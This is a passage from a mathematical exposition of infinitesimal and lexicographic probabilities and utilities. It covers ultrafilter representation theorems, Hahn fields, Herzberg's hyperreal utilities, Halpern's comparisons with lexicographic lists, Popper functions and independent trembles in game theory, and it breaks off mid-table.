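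**We find a real-valued functional for each finite set.** Let D be a finite set of gambles. We drop those that are exactly as good as getting nothing, and reverse the signs of those that are worse. The remaining gambles f₁, …, fₙ are all better than getting nothing. By the conditions on sums and scaling, every weighted average of them is also better than getting nothing, so no average equals zero.

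The combinations of f₁, …, fₙ form a finite-dimensional space, so we can give them coordinates. The averages then form a closed convex shape that misses the origin. Let m be its nearest point to the origin. Every average a satisfies m·a ≥ m·m > 0, where · is the dot product, since otherwise moving slightly from m towards a would bring us nearer to the origin. Let φ_D(f) = m·f for these combinations. This real-valued linear functional is positive on f₁, …, fₙ, so it has the right sign on every member of D. (If every gamble in D is exactly as good as nothing, let φ_D be zero.) If D contains the sure gain, divide φ_D by its value there, so that the sure gain has value 1. For gambles outside this space, set φ_D to 0.

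A fine ultrafilter on the finite subsets of the linear space combines the functionals φ_D into one expectation E, where E(f) is the class of the family whose term at D is φ_D(f). For any f and g, the sets D that contain both form a large collection. On all of these, φ_D(rf + sg) = rφ_D(f) + sφ_D(g), so E is linear. The sets that contain the sure gain also form a large collection, so the sure gain has expectation 1. If f is better than nothing, φ_D(f) is positive for every D that contains f, so E(f) > 0. Similarly, E(f) is negative if f is worse than nothing and zero if f is indifferent to nothing. E therefore represents the preference, and it respects dominance because the preference does.

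The proof doesn't need the Archimedean axiom because finitely many strict preferences cannot violate it. In the coin example, suppose D contains the gamble h and a few comparisons in which tails pays a bonus. A real probability of 1/2 + d for heads represents all of them if d is positive and less than r/(4 + 2r), where r is the smallest bonus. For a bonus of one cent, any positive d below about 0.0025 works. As we add smaller bonuses to D, d must shrink, but it can always stay positive. The class of all these values of d is the infinitesimal δ.

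### Reading off probabilities

If the space contains the bet that pays 1 when an event A occurs and 0 otherwise, let P(A) be the expectation of that bet. The whole set of states has probability 1. The bet on the union of two disjoint events is the sum of the bets on each, so P is finitely additive. P is also regular, meaning that every possible event has positive probability, because a bet on a possible event weakly dominates the gamble that always pays 0.

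If a gamble has finitely many possible payoffs, its expectation is the sum of each payoff times its probability. For a bounded gamble with infinitely many payoffs, the probabilities determine only the standard part of the expectation. Rounding the payoffs down to multiples of 1/n leaves finitely many of them and changes the expectation by at most 1/n, so doing this for every positive integer n determines the expectation up to an infinitesimal.

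Two expectations can give every event the same probability and still differ on gambles with infinitely many payoffs. Let E be an expectation and f a bounded gamble with infinitely many payoffs, and choose a real-valued linear functional λ that is 1 on f and 0 on every gamble with finitely many payoffs. In a larger field, let η be a positive infinitesimal smaller than every positive value of E. Then E + ηλ is also an expectation. It respects dominance, since the added term is too small to reverse any strict inequality, and it gives every event the same probability as E does. But it gives f the value E(f) + η. An agent's preferences over all gambles can therefore contain more information than their preferences over bets on events.

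### Agents who cannot compare everything

No expectation can represent an incomplete preference, because any two values in an ordered field are comparable. But an expectation can agree with one, meaning that it preserves every preference and indifference the agent has. If the other conditions hold, a small change to the proof gives such an expectation. For each finite set D, we require φ_D to be positive on the members of D that the agent strictly prefers to getting nothing, and extend it linearly to all gambles in the space. The resulting expectation ranks every pair of gambles, so it also extends the agent's preference to a complete one.

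For example, suppose an agent relies on two experts, one of whom gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. The agent finds one gamble at least as good as another only if both experts do, so it can't compare $1 on heads with $1 on tails. A probability of 0.5 agrees with this incomplete preference, but 0.4 does not. Suppose a gamble wins $3 on heads and loses $2 on tails. The first expert is indifferent between this gamble and nothing, and the second prefers the gamble, so the agent strictly prefers it. But at a probability of 0.4 its expected value is zero. At 0.4 + δ, where δ is a positive infinitesimal, its expected value is 5δ. This adjustment lets the agent side with the first expert wherever that expert has a strict preference, and with the second elsewhere.

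An agent may also have stated only a few preferences, over gambles that don't form a linear space. Pedersen and Alexander prove that any coherent set of preferences extends to a coherent set on any larger collection of gambles. Their test of coherence must allow combinations with irrational coefficients, as one of their examples demonstrates. Let the states be the positive rational numbers q, and consider two gambles:

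- g₁ pays (q + √2)/(2√2·q) if q < √2 and loses that amount if q > √2;
- g₂ loses 1 if q < √2 and pays 1 if q > √2.

Suppose the agent judges g₁ and g₂ each worse than getting nothing. For any positive rational c, the combination cg₁ + g₂ has a negative payoff in state q = c, so it does not dominate getting nothing. But √2·g₁ + g₂ pays |q − √2|/(2q), which is positive in every state. The agent's judgments are therefore incoherent, although we can't detect this using only rational multiples.

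### Building the values one gamble at a time

We can also give gambles their values one at a time, using the earlier gap-filling construction, instead of combining many functionals. Suppose E already represents the preference on some linear space, and let g be a new gamble. If g is indifferent to an old gamble, we give it the same value. Otherwise, we choose a value for g between the values of the old gambles worse than g and those of the old gambles better than g, enlarging the field if it has no such value. We then set E(cg + f) = cE(g) + E(f) for every real c and every old gamble f.

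With this choice of E(g), all the new comparisons are correct. For positive c, cg + f is better than nothing exactly when g is better than −f/c, which is exactly when E(g) is above E(−f/c). For negative c, the comparisons of g with −f/c and of E(g) with E(−f/c) both reverse. Repeating the step gives every gamble a value.

In the coin example, we start with sure amounts of money, which have real values. The gamble h is better than 0 but worse than every positive real amount, so its value cannot be a real number. We therefore add an infinitesimal to the field and use it as the value of h.

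This method keeps the old expectation when the agent considers new gambles, whereas repeating the ultrafilter proof for the larger space may produce entirely different values. Suppose the states are the points from 0 to 1, and at first the agent considers only gambles that pay the same amount c at all but finitely many points. Let the expectation of such a gamble be c plus ε times the sum of its payoffs' differences from c. Each point then has probability ε.

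The agent now also considers bets on intervals. One extension gives the interval from a to b the probability (b − a)(1 − ε) if it includes exactly one endpoint, ε more than that if it includes both, and ε less if it includes neither. For example, the interval from 0 to 1/2, including both endpoints, has probability 1/2 + ε/2, and the remaining points up to and including 1 have probability 1/2 − ε/2. These add up to 1, and each single point keeps its original probability of ε.

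The same method works when an agent divides the states more finely. Each old gamble then pays the same amount in all the parts of each old state, so the method can keep the old gamble's value and fit the values of the new gambles around it.

### Values as power series

Pedersen and Alexander recall that Pedersen asserted the result of an ultrafilter construction in an earlier paper without giving the details. Their own proof uses power series, which directly show the relative sizes of the agent's preferences.

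Two gambles better than nothing have the same order of magnitude if some whole multiple of each is better than the other. The almost-fair coin has two orders of magnitude, one containing the sure gain and the other containing h. A gamble that pays x on heads and y on tails equals (x + y)/2 times the sure gain plus (x − y)/2 times h. If we give h the value ε, the expectation is

(x + y)/2 + (x − y)ε/2,

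so heads has probability 1/2 + ε/2.

If there are infinitely many orders of magnitude, representing a gamble may take infinitely many terms. Melvin Hausner and James Wendel's 1952 version of Hans Hahn's embedding theorem represents each gamble as a series with one real coefficient for each order of magnitude. The first coefficient where two gambles differ determines which is better. For lotteries, *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the orders of magnitude by sorting the intervals between lotteries into classes.

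These series can be added and compared, but multiplying them also requires adding their exponents, because ε^α·ε^β = ε^(α+β). The orders of magnitude are ranked, but we have no way to add them. Pedersen and Alexander solve this by choosing one gamble v to represent each order of magnitude, with the sure gain representing its own. They give v the value ε^(1−v), where the exponent 1 − v is the gamble equal to the sure gain minus v. Gambles can serve as exponents because they can be added and the agent's preferences order them. The sure gain has exponent 0 and value 1. If v is better than w, then 1 − v is a smaller exponent than 1 − w, so v has the larger value.

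The resulting Hahn field is Archimedean complete, which means that we cannot enlarge it without adding new orders of magnitude. It is not always the smallest such field containing a copy of the agent's space of gambles, although Pedersen and Alexander state that it is. Suppose there are three orders of magnitude, represented by the sure gain, h and k, each infinitely smaller than the one before. The field of Laurent series, which have whole-number exponents and at most finitely many negative ones, can represent them by 1, ε and ε². This field is also a Hahn field, and so Archimedean complete.

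In Pedersen and Alexander's field, the exponents of h and k differ by h − k, which is infinitely smaller than 1 − h. So every power of the infinitesimal ε^(h−k) is larger than the infinitesimal ε^(1−h). No two positive infinitesimal Laurent series are related in this way, because a high enough power of either is smaller than the other. So although the Laurent field contains a copy of the gambles, it contains no copy of Pedersen and Alexander's field. This does not affect their representation theorem, which requires only that the field be large enough.

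### From lotteries to a linear space

The lotteries of von Neumann and Morgenstern do not form a linear space, because the probabilities in the sum of two lotteries total 2. In 1954 Hausner solved this by using differences between lotteries. If p and q are lotteries and c is a positive real number, c(p − q) gives each outcome a real weight, and the weights sum to zero. These scaled differences form a linear space, in which c(p − q) ranks above zero if p is better than q.

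We need to check that this doesn't depend on how we write the difference. Suppose c(p − q) = c′(p′ − q′), and let t = c/(c + c′). Rearranging gives

tp + (1 − t)q′ = tq + (1 − t)p′.

If p is better than q, then by independence the left side is better than tq + (1 − t)q′. The right side is the same lottery as the left, so it is also better than tq + (1 − t)q′, and so p′ is better than q′, again by independence. Similar reasoning shows that if two differences are each better than nothing, so is their sum.

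The ultrafilter proof now applies, with any difference better than nothing in place of the sure gain. If the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, we can give them all the value 0. Fix a lottery p₀ and let U(p) = E(p − p₀). Then U(tp + (1 − t)q) = tU(p) + (1 − t)U(q) for every real t from 0 to 1, so U(p) is the expected utility of the outcomes of p. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without the Archimedean axiom. The method also covers acts that assign a lottery to each state, although their value need not be expressible using a single probability and a single utility function.

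In the penny example, the difference between the status quo and death is better than every real multiple of the difference between a penny and the status quo, so its value is infinitely larger.

Hausner's method works for any options the agent can mix. According to *An embedding of a utility space in an ordered vector space*, any utility space has a copy inside an ordered vector space in which mixtures become weighted averages. An ordered vector space is enough for ranking options. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) uses values in partially ordered vector spaces, which don't require multiplying one value by another and can also describe incomplete preferences. We need a field to multiply probabilities by utilities when both may be infinitesimal, or to divide one probability by another to get a conditional probability.

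*The hyperreals and the von Neumann - Morgenstern representation theorem* (Pruss 2024) gives a short proof that starts with finitely many outcomes. In that case, Hausner's theorem assigns each lottery a list of real utilities u₀, …, uₙ₋₁, with earlier entries taking priority. We can turn the list into the single number u₀ + u₁ε + … + uₙ₋₁εⁿ⁻¹, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. If there are infinitely many outcomes, Pruss does this for every finite set of them and combines the results with an ultrafilter. Each finite representation ranks all lotteries over its outcomes correctly, whereas each functional φ_D has to be correct for only finitely many gambles.

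Pruss also shows that a form of continuity returns if we allow mixtures with hyperreal weights. Suppose a is worse than b and b is worse than c. The mixture that gives c the weight

t = (U(b) − U(a))/(U(c) − U(a))

and a the rest is exactly as good as b. If a penny has utility 1, the status quo 0 and death −ω, the agent is indifferent to a gamble in which death has probability 1/(1 + ω). The original preference over lotteries with real weights still violates the Archimedean axiom.

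### Keeping continuity for hyperreal odds

Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, assumes what Pruss derives. Herzberg fixes a hyperreal field in advance and considers preferences over lotteries whose probabilities can be any hyperreals from 0 to 1. Independence must hold for hyperreal weights as well as real ones. Infinitesimal continuity requires that if x is worse than y and y is worse than z, then some mixture of x and z is worse than y and another is better. The weights in these mixtures must be strictly between 0 and 1 but may be infinitesimally close to either. Herzberg proves that complete and transitive preferences meet these requirements exactly when a hyperreal-valued utility represents them, provided the preferences are internal.

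If we build the hyperreals from sequences, an internal preference comes from a sequence of preferences over ordinary lotteries. At a large set of positions, these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so each has a real-valued utility function. The equivalence classes of sequences of these utilities give the hyperreal utility. The theorem is in effect the classical one carried over by transfer.

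The two theorems therefore cover different agents. Herzberg's theorem doesn't apply to an agent who refuses to risk death for a penny at any positive probability in the chosen hyperreal field, because that refusal violates infinitesimal continuity. We can still represent this agent if we enlarge the field and give death the utility −Ω, where Ω exceeds every number in the old field. For any positive chance of death t in the old field, the expected loss tΩ is greater than 1, since 1/t is less than Ω.

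Herzberg aims to defend Blaise Pascal's argument that one should wager on God's existence because salvation is infinitely good. If salvation had the utility ∞ of ordinary calculus, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager on God would have the same expected utility as wagering outright, since ∞/2 = ∞. If its utility is instead an infinite hyperreal I, wagering outright is better, since I/2 is less than I.

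An earlier theorem, in Herzberg's *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (2009), keeps ordinary continuity for most outcomes and adds outcomes x₁, …, xₙ, where any positive real chance of xₖ is better than every outcome at a lower level. The classical theorem provides real utilities at the bottom level, and xₖ has utility Iᵏ for some infinite hyperreal I. Reversing the order of preference gives a similar result for infinitely bad outcomes, such as death in the penny example.

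### How large must the field be?

By the theorem, each preference has a suitable field, but no single field works for all preferences. An expectation for all gambles provides a regular probability on all events, which needs a field with at least as many elements as there are states. Bets on single states alone can require this many values. Pedersen and Alexander prove that every complete ranking of these bets is coherent, since any finitely many states can have positive real probabilities in the required order. An agent could therefore coherently rank all the bets strictly, and an expectation must then give every state a different probability.

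We therefore have to know which gambles the agent is comparing before we choose the field. Once we have fixed the linear space of gambles, one field is enough for every preference on it, because the proof above used a fine ultrafilter on the finite subsets of that space, which we can choose without knowing the preference. Only the functionals φ_D depend on the preference. If there are finitely many states, any non-Archimedean field will do, because n states allow at most n orders of magnitude, which the values 1, ε, …, εⁿ⁻¹ can represent.

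John Conway's surreal numbers contain a copy of every ordered field, so this single number system could supply values for all these preferences. But there are too many surreal numbers to form a set, so they are not a field in the usual sense. Herzberg found it unclear how to prove a von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with surreal utilities. For lotteries with real probabilities, such a theorem now follows from the linear theorem, since we can represent the preference in an ordinary field and then copy that field into the surreals.

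## Do lexicographic probabilities represent the same preferences?

An agent can treat some events as infinitely unlikely without using infinitesimals. Instead of one probability, the agent keeps several ordinary ones in a fixed order and uses the later ones only to break ties. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel's *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* develops this idea for finitely many states. In that setting, these ordered lists represent the same preferences over real-valued gambles as infinitesimal probabilities do. With infinitely many states, some infinitesimal probabilities have no equivalent list.

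### Probabilities in order of priority

A lexicographic probability system is a list p₁, p₂, …, p_K of real-valued probabilities on the same states. Of two acts, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility under p₁. If their expected utilities are equal, the agent compares them under p₂, and so on down the list.

For a die, p₁ could give each of the 6 faces probability 1/6, while p₂ gives each of the 12 edges 1/12 and p₃ gives each of the 8 corners 1/8. An agent with these beliefs prefers $1 on "face 2 or any edge" to $1 on face 1, because the two bets are equally likely to win under p₁ and the first is more likely to win under p₂. But if the prize on face 1 rises by any real amount, the agent prefers the bet on face 1, because it is now better under p₁.

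Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel use Anscombe and Aumann's acts, which assign a lottery to each of finitely many states. They make four assumptions.

1. The preference is complete and transitive, and some act is better than another.
2. Independence holds.
3. The agent ranks lotteries the same way in every state that is not null.
4. The Archimedean axiom holds for acts that differ in only one state.

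Preferences satisfy these assumptions exactly when some real-valued utility function and some lexicographic probability system, which is an ordered list of probabilities, represent them. The list needs no more probabilities than there are states. Anscombe and Aumann's theorem makes the same assumptions, except that it applies the Archimedean axiom to all acts.

The proof starts within a single state, where all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms hold, so the agent has a real-valued utility function. The third assumption makes this function the same in every state. Acts can then be treated as gambles, and by Hausner's theorem the agent ranks them lexicographically by a list of linear functions. If a later function gives some state a negative weight, an earlier function must give that state a positive weight. Adding a large enough multiple of the earlier functions to the later function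 removes the negative weight without changing how the later function breaks ties.

The agent who refuses to risk death for a penny at any real odds still violates the fourth assumption, because a penny, the status quo and death can all be outcomes in the same state. The theorem therefore covers agents whose beliefs violate the Archimedean axiom but whose tastes do not. (If tastes violate it too, the weights on utilities may have to be matrices rather than numbers.)

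If no state is null, each state has positive probability under at least one measure in the list, and the agent respects weak dominance. Suppose f is at least as good as g in every state and better in some. Then f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every measure in the list, and a higher one under the first measure that gives positive probability to a state where f is better, so the agent prefers f.

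### One coin, represented both ways

Suppose a coin can land on heads, tails or its edge, and an agent has the list

p₁ = (1/2, 1/2, 0), p₂ = (1/2, 0, 1/2).

To turn the list into a single probability, we give p₂ an infinitesimal weight:

P = (1 − ε)p₁ + εp₂ = (1/2, 1/2 − ε/2, ε/2).

The following gambles show the payoffs on heads, tails and edge in that order.

| Gamble | Expected value under p₁ | Under p₂ | Under P |
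|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2) | 1 | 3/2 | 1 + ε/2 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 − ε/2 |

Both methods rank the gambles from top to bottom. (1, 1, 0) ranks below (2, 0, 0), but adding a prize of 2 on the edge turns it into (1, 1, 2), which ranks above (2, 0, 0). An unlikely event can reverse the preference for (2, 0, 0) over (1, 1, 0) because that preference was also infinitesimal.

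The agreement holds for all real-valued gambles. To compare f with g, let E₁ and E₂ be the expected values of f − g under p₁ and p₂. The expected value of f − g under P is then (1 − ε)E₁ + εE₂. If E₁ is not zero, it determines the sign, because E₂ is real and εE₂ is therefore infinitesimal. If E₁ is zero, E₂ determines the sign. The lexicographic rule gives the same ranking in both cases, and the same argument works for longer lists with the weights ε, ε², ε³ and so on.

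Any other positive infinitesimal, such as 5ε or ε², would give the same ranking. The choice of infinitesimal matters only if payoffs can be infinite or infinitesimal. For example, a prize of 2/ε on the edge has an expected value of 1 under P, but ε if we replace ε by ε² in the definition of P.

The list isn't unique either, since (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the average of p₁ and p₂, breaks ties the same way as p₂. In general, p₁ is unique, and in a list of minimal length we can replace a later probability only with a combination of it and earlier ones.

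When the agent learns that an event B has occurred, it drops every probability in the list that gives B the value 0 and conditions the others on B. If it learns that the coin did not land on heads, p₁ makes tails certain and p₂ makes the edge certain. Conditioning the single probability gives a matching result, since P(edge)/P(not heads) = (ε/2)/(1/2) = ε.

### From one probability back to a list

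In *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, Halpern calls two representations of belief equivalent if they rank all real-valued gambles the same way by expected value. (For simplicity, he considers only gambles with countably many payoffs.) With finitely many states, every lexicographic probability is equivalent to some infinitesimal-valued probability, and vice versa.

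We have seen how to combine a list into one probability. We can also turn a probability P into a list by separating its orders of magnitude.

1. Round each state's probability to its standard part. This gives the first probability in the list, p₁.
2. Subtract p₁ from P. The differences are infinitesimal and add up to zero.
3. Divide the differences by the largest of their absolute values and round again, which gives a list of real numbers d.
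4. Average the probabilities found so far (at first, only p₁) and add cd, where c is a positive real number small enough to keep every entry at or above zero. This gives the next probability. Such a c exists because d can be negative only where an earlier probability is positive.
5. Subtract the part of P that d accounts for, and repeat from step 3 until nothing remains.

For the coin, the differences are (0, −ε/2, ε/2), so d = (0, −1, 1). Taking c = 1/2 gives p₂ = (1/2, 0, 1/2). The process always ends because each round eliminates the remainder in at least one more state.

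Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel had already used an ultrafilter to show that, if no state is null, a real-valued utility function and a single infinitesimal-valued probability can represent the preferences in their theorem. As Halpern points out, the infinitesimal-valued probability that matches a given list in their result may depend on the utility function. Halpern's result gives one that works for every utility function.

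### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, a list may have to be infinitely long. Halpern requires it to be well-ordered, so that if two gambles have different expected values anywhere in the list, there is a first place where they differ. Every such list is equivalent to an infinitesimal-valued probability. The construction again uses powers of ε as weights, but the exponents have to include infinite whole numbers because a list can continue beyond every finite position.

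The converse fails. Halpern's example is a fair lottery over the whole numbers in which the agent can bet on any finite set of tickets or on the complement of any finite set. A set of n tickets has probability nε, and its complement has probability 1 − nε. Suppose some list ranked all these bets the same way.

1. A bet on ticket 1 is better than nothing, so some probability in the list gives ticket 1 a positive real value r.
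2. The agent is indifferent between $1 on one ticket and $1 on another. In a lexicographic ranking, indifference requires equal expected values throughout the list, so this probability gives every ticket the value r.
3. Any set of more than 1/r tickets then has a probability above 1, which is impossible.

The difficulty comes from requiring each measure in the list to be a probability, not from lexicographic comparison. A gamble that pays c on all but finitely many tickets is worth c + tε, where t is the sum of the differences between its payoffs and c. We can rank these gambles by comparing c first and then t. But t is not an expected value under any probability. It equals n for a bet on n tickets, so it has no upper bound, and −n for a bet on all the other tickets. Halpern describes an older theory by Alfréd Rényi in which the measures in a list need not total 1. The second measure can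 then count tickets, which is enough to recover the conditional probabilities.

Requiring the list to be well-ordered also excludes some beliefs. In another of Halpern's examples, each ticket is infinitely more likely than the one before. We can build such a lottery in the Levi-Civita field by giving ticket n the probability ε^(1/n) and letting the agent bet on the same events as before. In an equivalent list, the first probability that is positive on ticket 2 would have to come before the first that is positive on ticket 1. Otherwise, a large enough real prize on ticket 1 would be at least as good as $1 on ticket 2. Similarly, the first that is positive on ticket 3 would have to come before the first that is positive on ticket 2, and so on without end, but a well-ordered list has no infinite descending sequence.

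The preferences still don't match under Halpern's definition of countable additivity. The earlier countably additive lottery, with probabilities 1/2 + ε, 1/4 − ε, 1/8 + ε/2, 1/16 − ε/2, …, is a counterexample. Let aⱼ be the real part of the jth probability and bⱼ its coefficient of ε. If two gambles tie on the real parts, the preference between them depends on the coefficients of ε. A probability that breaks these ties correctly must therefore give state j the value αaⱼ + βbⱼ for some real α and positive β. At state 2k this equals α/4ᵏ − 2β/2ᵏ, which is negative for large k, so no such probability exists.

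### Conditional probabilities as the starting point

A Popper function, as we saw, gives real-valued conditional probabilities P(A | B) even if B has probability zero. For each possible event B, these values form a finitely additive probability with P(B | B) = 1. They must also obey the product rule

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C)·P(B | A and C).

A conditional probability system, which Roger Myerson introduced into game theory, applies the same rules to finitely many states.

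With finitely many states, these systems correspond exactly to lists in which no state has positive probability more than once, like the list for the die. To get P(A | B) from such a list, we take the first probability that gives B a positive value and condition it on B. To recover the list, we start with the probabilities conditional on all the states, then condition on the states that received zero, and so on.

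The coin's list is not of this type, and no equivalent list is. Any probability that can replace p₂ is a combination of p₁ and p₂ with total weight 1, and both give heads the value 1/2, so the replacement does too. If we round the coin's conditional probabilities to real numbers, we get the same values as for (1/2 − ε/2, 1/2 − ε/2, ε). But an agent with the latter probabilities is indifferent between $1 on heads and $1 on tails, while our agent prefers heads, so the Popper function omits this preference. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel note that we could split heads into heads on an ordinary toss and heads on a rigged one, and give only the ordinary toss positive probability in p₁ and only the rigged toss in p₂. But if no one can tell the two tosses apart, the agent cannot bet on them separately, and we can't infer the split from the agent's preferences.

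This example bears on a disagreement between Halpern and the philosopher Vann McGee. In 1994 McGee proved that Popper functions match infinitesimal-valued probabilities if infinitesimal differences in conditional probability are ignored, and he concluded that the two approaches are equivalent. Halpern proves essentially the same theorem but rejects the conclusion, because ignoring those differences means treating agents who make different choices as the same. Halpern's standard is the relevant one for studying preferences.

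The fair lottery over the whole numbers has a Popper function, which gives each ticket probability zero but gives ticket 1 probability 1/3 given that the winner is 1, 2 or 3. The same argument as before shows that no list produces this function. Wolfgang Spohn showed in 1986 that every countably additive Popper function does come from a list of countably additive probabilities.

### Popper functions and ultrafilters

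Brickhill and Horsten prove that every finitely additive Popper function is infinitely close to some regular non-Archimedean probability. Conversely, rounding the conditional probabilities of any such probability gives a Popper function. Their result goes further than McGee's because their probability also satisfies the axioms of Benci and colleagues, so it comes from a fine ultrafilter and real weights. But those axioms don't allow one state to be infinitely less likely than another, so Brickhill and Horsten replace the original states with new ones.

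For the coin, we can replace heads, tails and edge with three infinite sets of new states and give every new state equal weight. We then use only finite sets that contain n heads-states, n tails-states and m edge-states, where n > m². Every finite set of new states is contained in one of these sets, so they form a large collection under some fine ultrafilter. Within each set, the probability of the edge given "edge or heads" is m/(m + n), which is less than 1/(1 + m). For each whole number k, the sets with m > k also form a large collection, so this conditional probability is infinitesimal. If there are infinitely many events, Brickhill and Horsten carry out a similar construction for each finite group of events and combine the results with another ultrafilter.

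Brickhill and Horsten conclude that Popper functions, these ultrafilter probabilities and lexicographic probabilities are "in a good sense interchangeable". That is fair for rounded conditional probabilities but not for preferences. We could instead have used finite sets with n + 1 heads-states and n tails-states. The Popper function would be the same, but the agent would prefer a bet on heads to an equal bet on tails. An earlier version of their work, *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016), leaves open whether a better choice of probability could always make the error a smaller order of infinitesimal.

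Their other theorem concerns the values of ultrafilter probabilities when all states have equal weight. They choose a unit for each order of magnitude and write P(A) as a real multiple of one unit plus a smaller remainder. They then expand the remainder in the same way, through infinitely many steps if necessary. P(A) is less than P(B) exactly when A has the smaller term at the first place where the two expansions differ.

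The proof assumes that if a number in an enlarged field lies between two old numbers, some old number is nearest to it. This is not always true, since the number λ that we placed between the finite and the infinite hyperreals has no nearest hyperreal. But Hausner and Wendel's version of Hahn's theorem gives a lexicographic ranking of the values without this assumption.

The result is compatible with Halpern's counterexamples, because the coefficients for one order of magnitude can be negative and so need not form a probability. In the fair lottery, the set of all tickets except ticket 1 has probability 1 − ε, so its coefficient for ε is −1.

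### Independent events need multiplication

Hammond prefers numbers to lists because game trees require multiplication. The probability of a path through the tree is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and some of those moves may be mistakes, which game theorists call trembles. Suppose players A and B tremble independently, each with infinitesimal probability. Each player's list puts the intended move first and the tremble second. Together, the lists imply that "neither trembles" comes first and "both tremble" comes last, but they don't determine how "only A trembles" compares with "only B trembles". If A trembles with probability α and B with probability β, those events have probabilities α(1 − β) and (1 − α)β, which we can compare.

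With finitely many states, we can match any lexicographic list of probabilities without an ultrafilter. Hammond takes probabilities from the field of rational functions of ε, the smallest non-Archimedean field, and allows only ratios of polynomials with nonnegative coefficients, which are enough. Replacing ε with a small positive real number turns these infinitesimal probabilities into ordinary ones that give every tremble a small positive chance. If the infinitesimal probabilities P rank one gamble above another, so do the ordinary ones once ε is small enough.

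Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* puts non-Archimedean probabilities into decision trees. It derives a form of lexicographic expected utility from axioms about consistent behaviour, continuity, and a refinement assumption. The 1997 paper on subjective probabilities also obtains uniqueness, and it uses a small field that is complete as a metric space, so Cauchy sequences have limits in the field.

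Even one list covering both players does not determine whether their trembles are independent. In Halpern's example, each player trembles with probability ε, and both tremble with probability either ε² or ε³. The trembles are independent only if this last probability is ε·ε = ε². But both versions rank all real-valued gambles the same way, and both match the list with "neither trembles" first, then "exactly one trembles", with A and B equally likely to be the one, then "both tremble".

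This matters for game theory because Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium, a standard refinement of Nash equilibrium, assumes independent trembles. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (1991), Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel use their non-Archimedean theory of individual choice to characterise perfect equilibrium and the stricter proper equilibrium.

One might try to define independence without products. It isn't enough to require each joint probability to be infinitely close to a product. If trembles are infinitesimal, that condition holds even when one player's tremble makes the other's almost certain. A stronger condition is that learning what one player did never changes the agent's preferences among bets on the other's move. For real-valued probabilities, this is equivalent to having a product. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel report a counterexample by Myerson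 for infinitesimal ones, in which each player has three moves:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 − 2ε − 4ε² − 2ε³ − ε⁴ | ε | 2ε² |
| a₂ | ε | ε² | ε³ |
| a₃ | ε² | ε³ | ε⁴ |

In every row, b₁ is infinitely more likely than b₂, and b₂ than b₃, so learning A's move doesn't change preferences about B's. The same is true of the columns. Suppose that a product, with probability αᵢβⱼ in row i and column j, gave the same preferences. Preferences between bets with different real stakes determine the ratio of two cells up to an infinitesimal, so the product must have nearly the same ratios as the table. But for any product,

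(α₁β₃/α₃β₁) ÷ (α₁β₂/α₂β₁) = α₂β₃/α₃β₂.

According to the table, the left side is infinitely close to 2 ÷ 1 = 2, while the right side is infinitely close to ε³/ε³ = 1. So preferences can rule out independent trembles, as they do here, but in Halpern's example they could not establish that the trembles were independent.

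## When does the expectation split into probability times utility?

Most acts lead to outcomes such as money, illness or the loss of a species, which are not utilities. The linear value of such an act combines how likely the agent thinks each state is with how much the agent cares about what happens in that state. We can call this value an expected utility only if we can separate the probabilities from the utilities.

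### Outcomes with real utilities

Suppose there are n states and an act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state. Let V be a linear value that represents the agent's preferences. Fix an outcome x₀, the status quo, and let V be 0 for the act that gives x₀ in every state. For any lottery p, let Vₛ(p) be the value of getting p in state s and x₀ in all other states.

V is then a sum over states. For any act f, there are n acts that each agree with f in one state and give x₀ in the others. An equal mixture of these acts gives, in every state, f's lottery with probability 1/n and x₀ otherwise. This is the same as a mixture that puts weight 1/n on f and the rest on the status quo. Since V is linear, V(f) = V₁(f(s₁)) + … + Vₙ(f(sₙ)). Hammond uses this argument for infinitesimal probabilities, adapting a proof by Peter Fishburn for real ones.

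Now suppose that in every state that is not null, the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of the same real-valued utility function u. Choose the scale so that u(x₀) = 0 and some outcome x₁ has utility 1. Let x be an outcome with utility c between 0 and 1. A lottery that gives x₁ with chance c and x₀ otherwise also has expected utility c, so in state s the agent is indifferent between this lottery and x. Therefore

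Vₛ(x) = c·Vₛ(x₁) = u(x)·Vₛ(x₁).

The same formula holds for other utilities. If c > 1, we compare x₁ with a lottery that gives x with chance 1/c and x₀ otherwise. If c < 0, we compare x₀ with a lottery between x and x₁.

The value of an outcome in state s is therefore a fixed hyperreal, qₛ = Vₛ(x₁), times the outcome's real utility. Dividing each qₛ by their sum gives probabilities, some of which may be infinitesimal, and V becomes an expected utility. With infinitely many states, the argument still works for acts that give one lottery on each of finitely many events, if the agent ranks lotteries the same way given every non-null event.

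*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* describes the same agents using a list of real probabilities instead of one infinitesimal-valued probability. In both cases the utilities must be real. In the proof above, c must be real because a lottery can give x₁ with chance c only if c is an available probability.

### Outcomes ranked lexicographically

Consider an agent who ranks saving a species above any sum of money. An outcome (a, b) means a species saved and b dollars gained, and dollars matter only when the numbers of species are equal. There are two states, neither of them null. The agent values an act that gives x in state 1 and y in state 2 by the pair

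(xₐ + yₐ, x_b + yₐ + y_b),

and compares these pairs lexicographically. For lotteries, we use the average numbers of species and dollars.

The agent ranks outcomes the same way in both states. In state 1, the number of species comes first and dollars break ties. In state 2, the second entry is yₐ + y_b, but it matters only when the numbers of species are equal, and then y_b determines which sum is larger. The same holds for averages, so the agent's ranking of lotteries is state-independent too.

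Yet no utility function u combined with numerical probabilities P₁ and P₂ represents these preferences, whichever ordered field the values come from. Four acts are enough to show this.

| Act | In state 1 | In state 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
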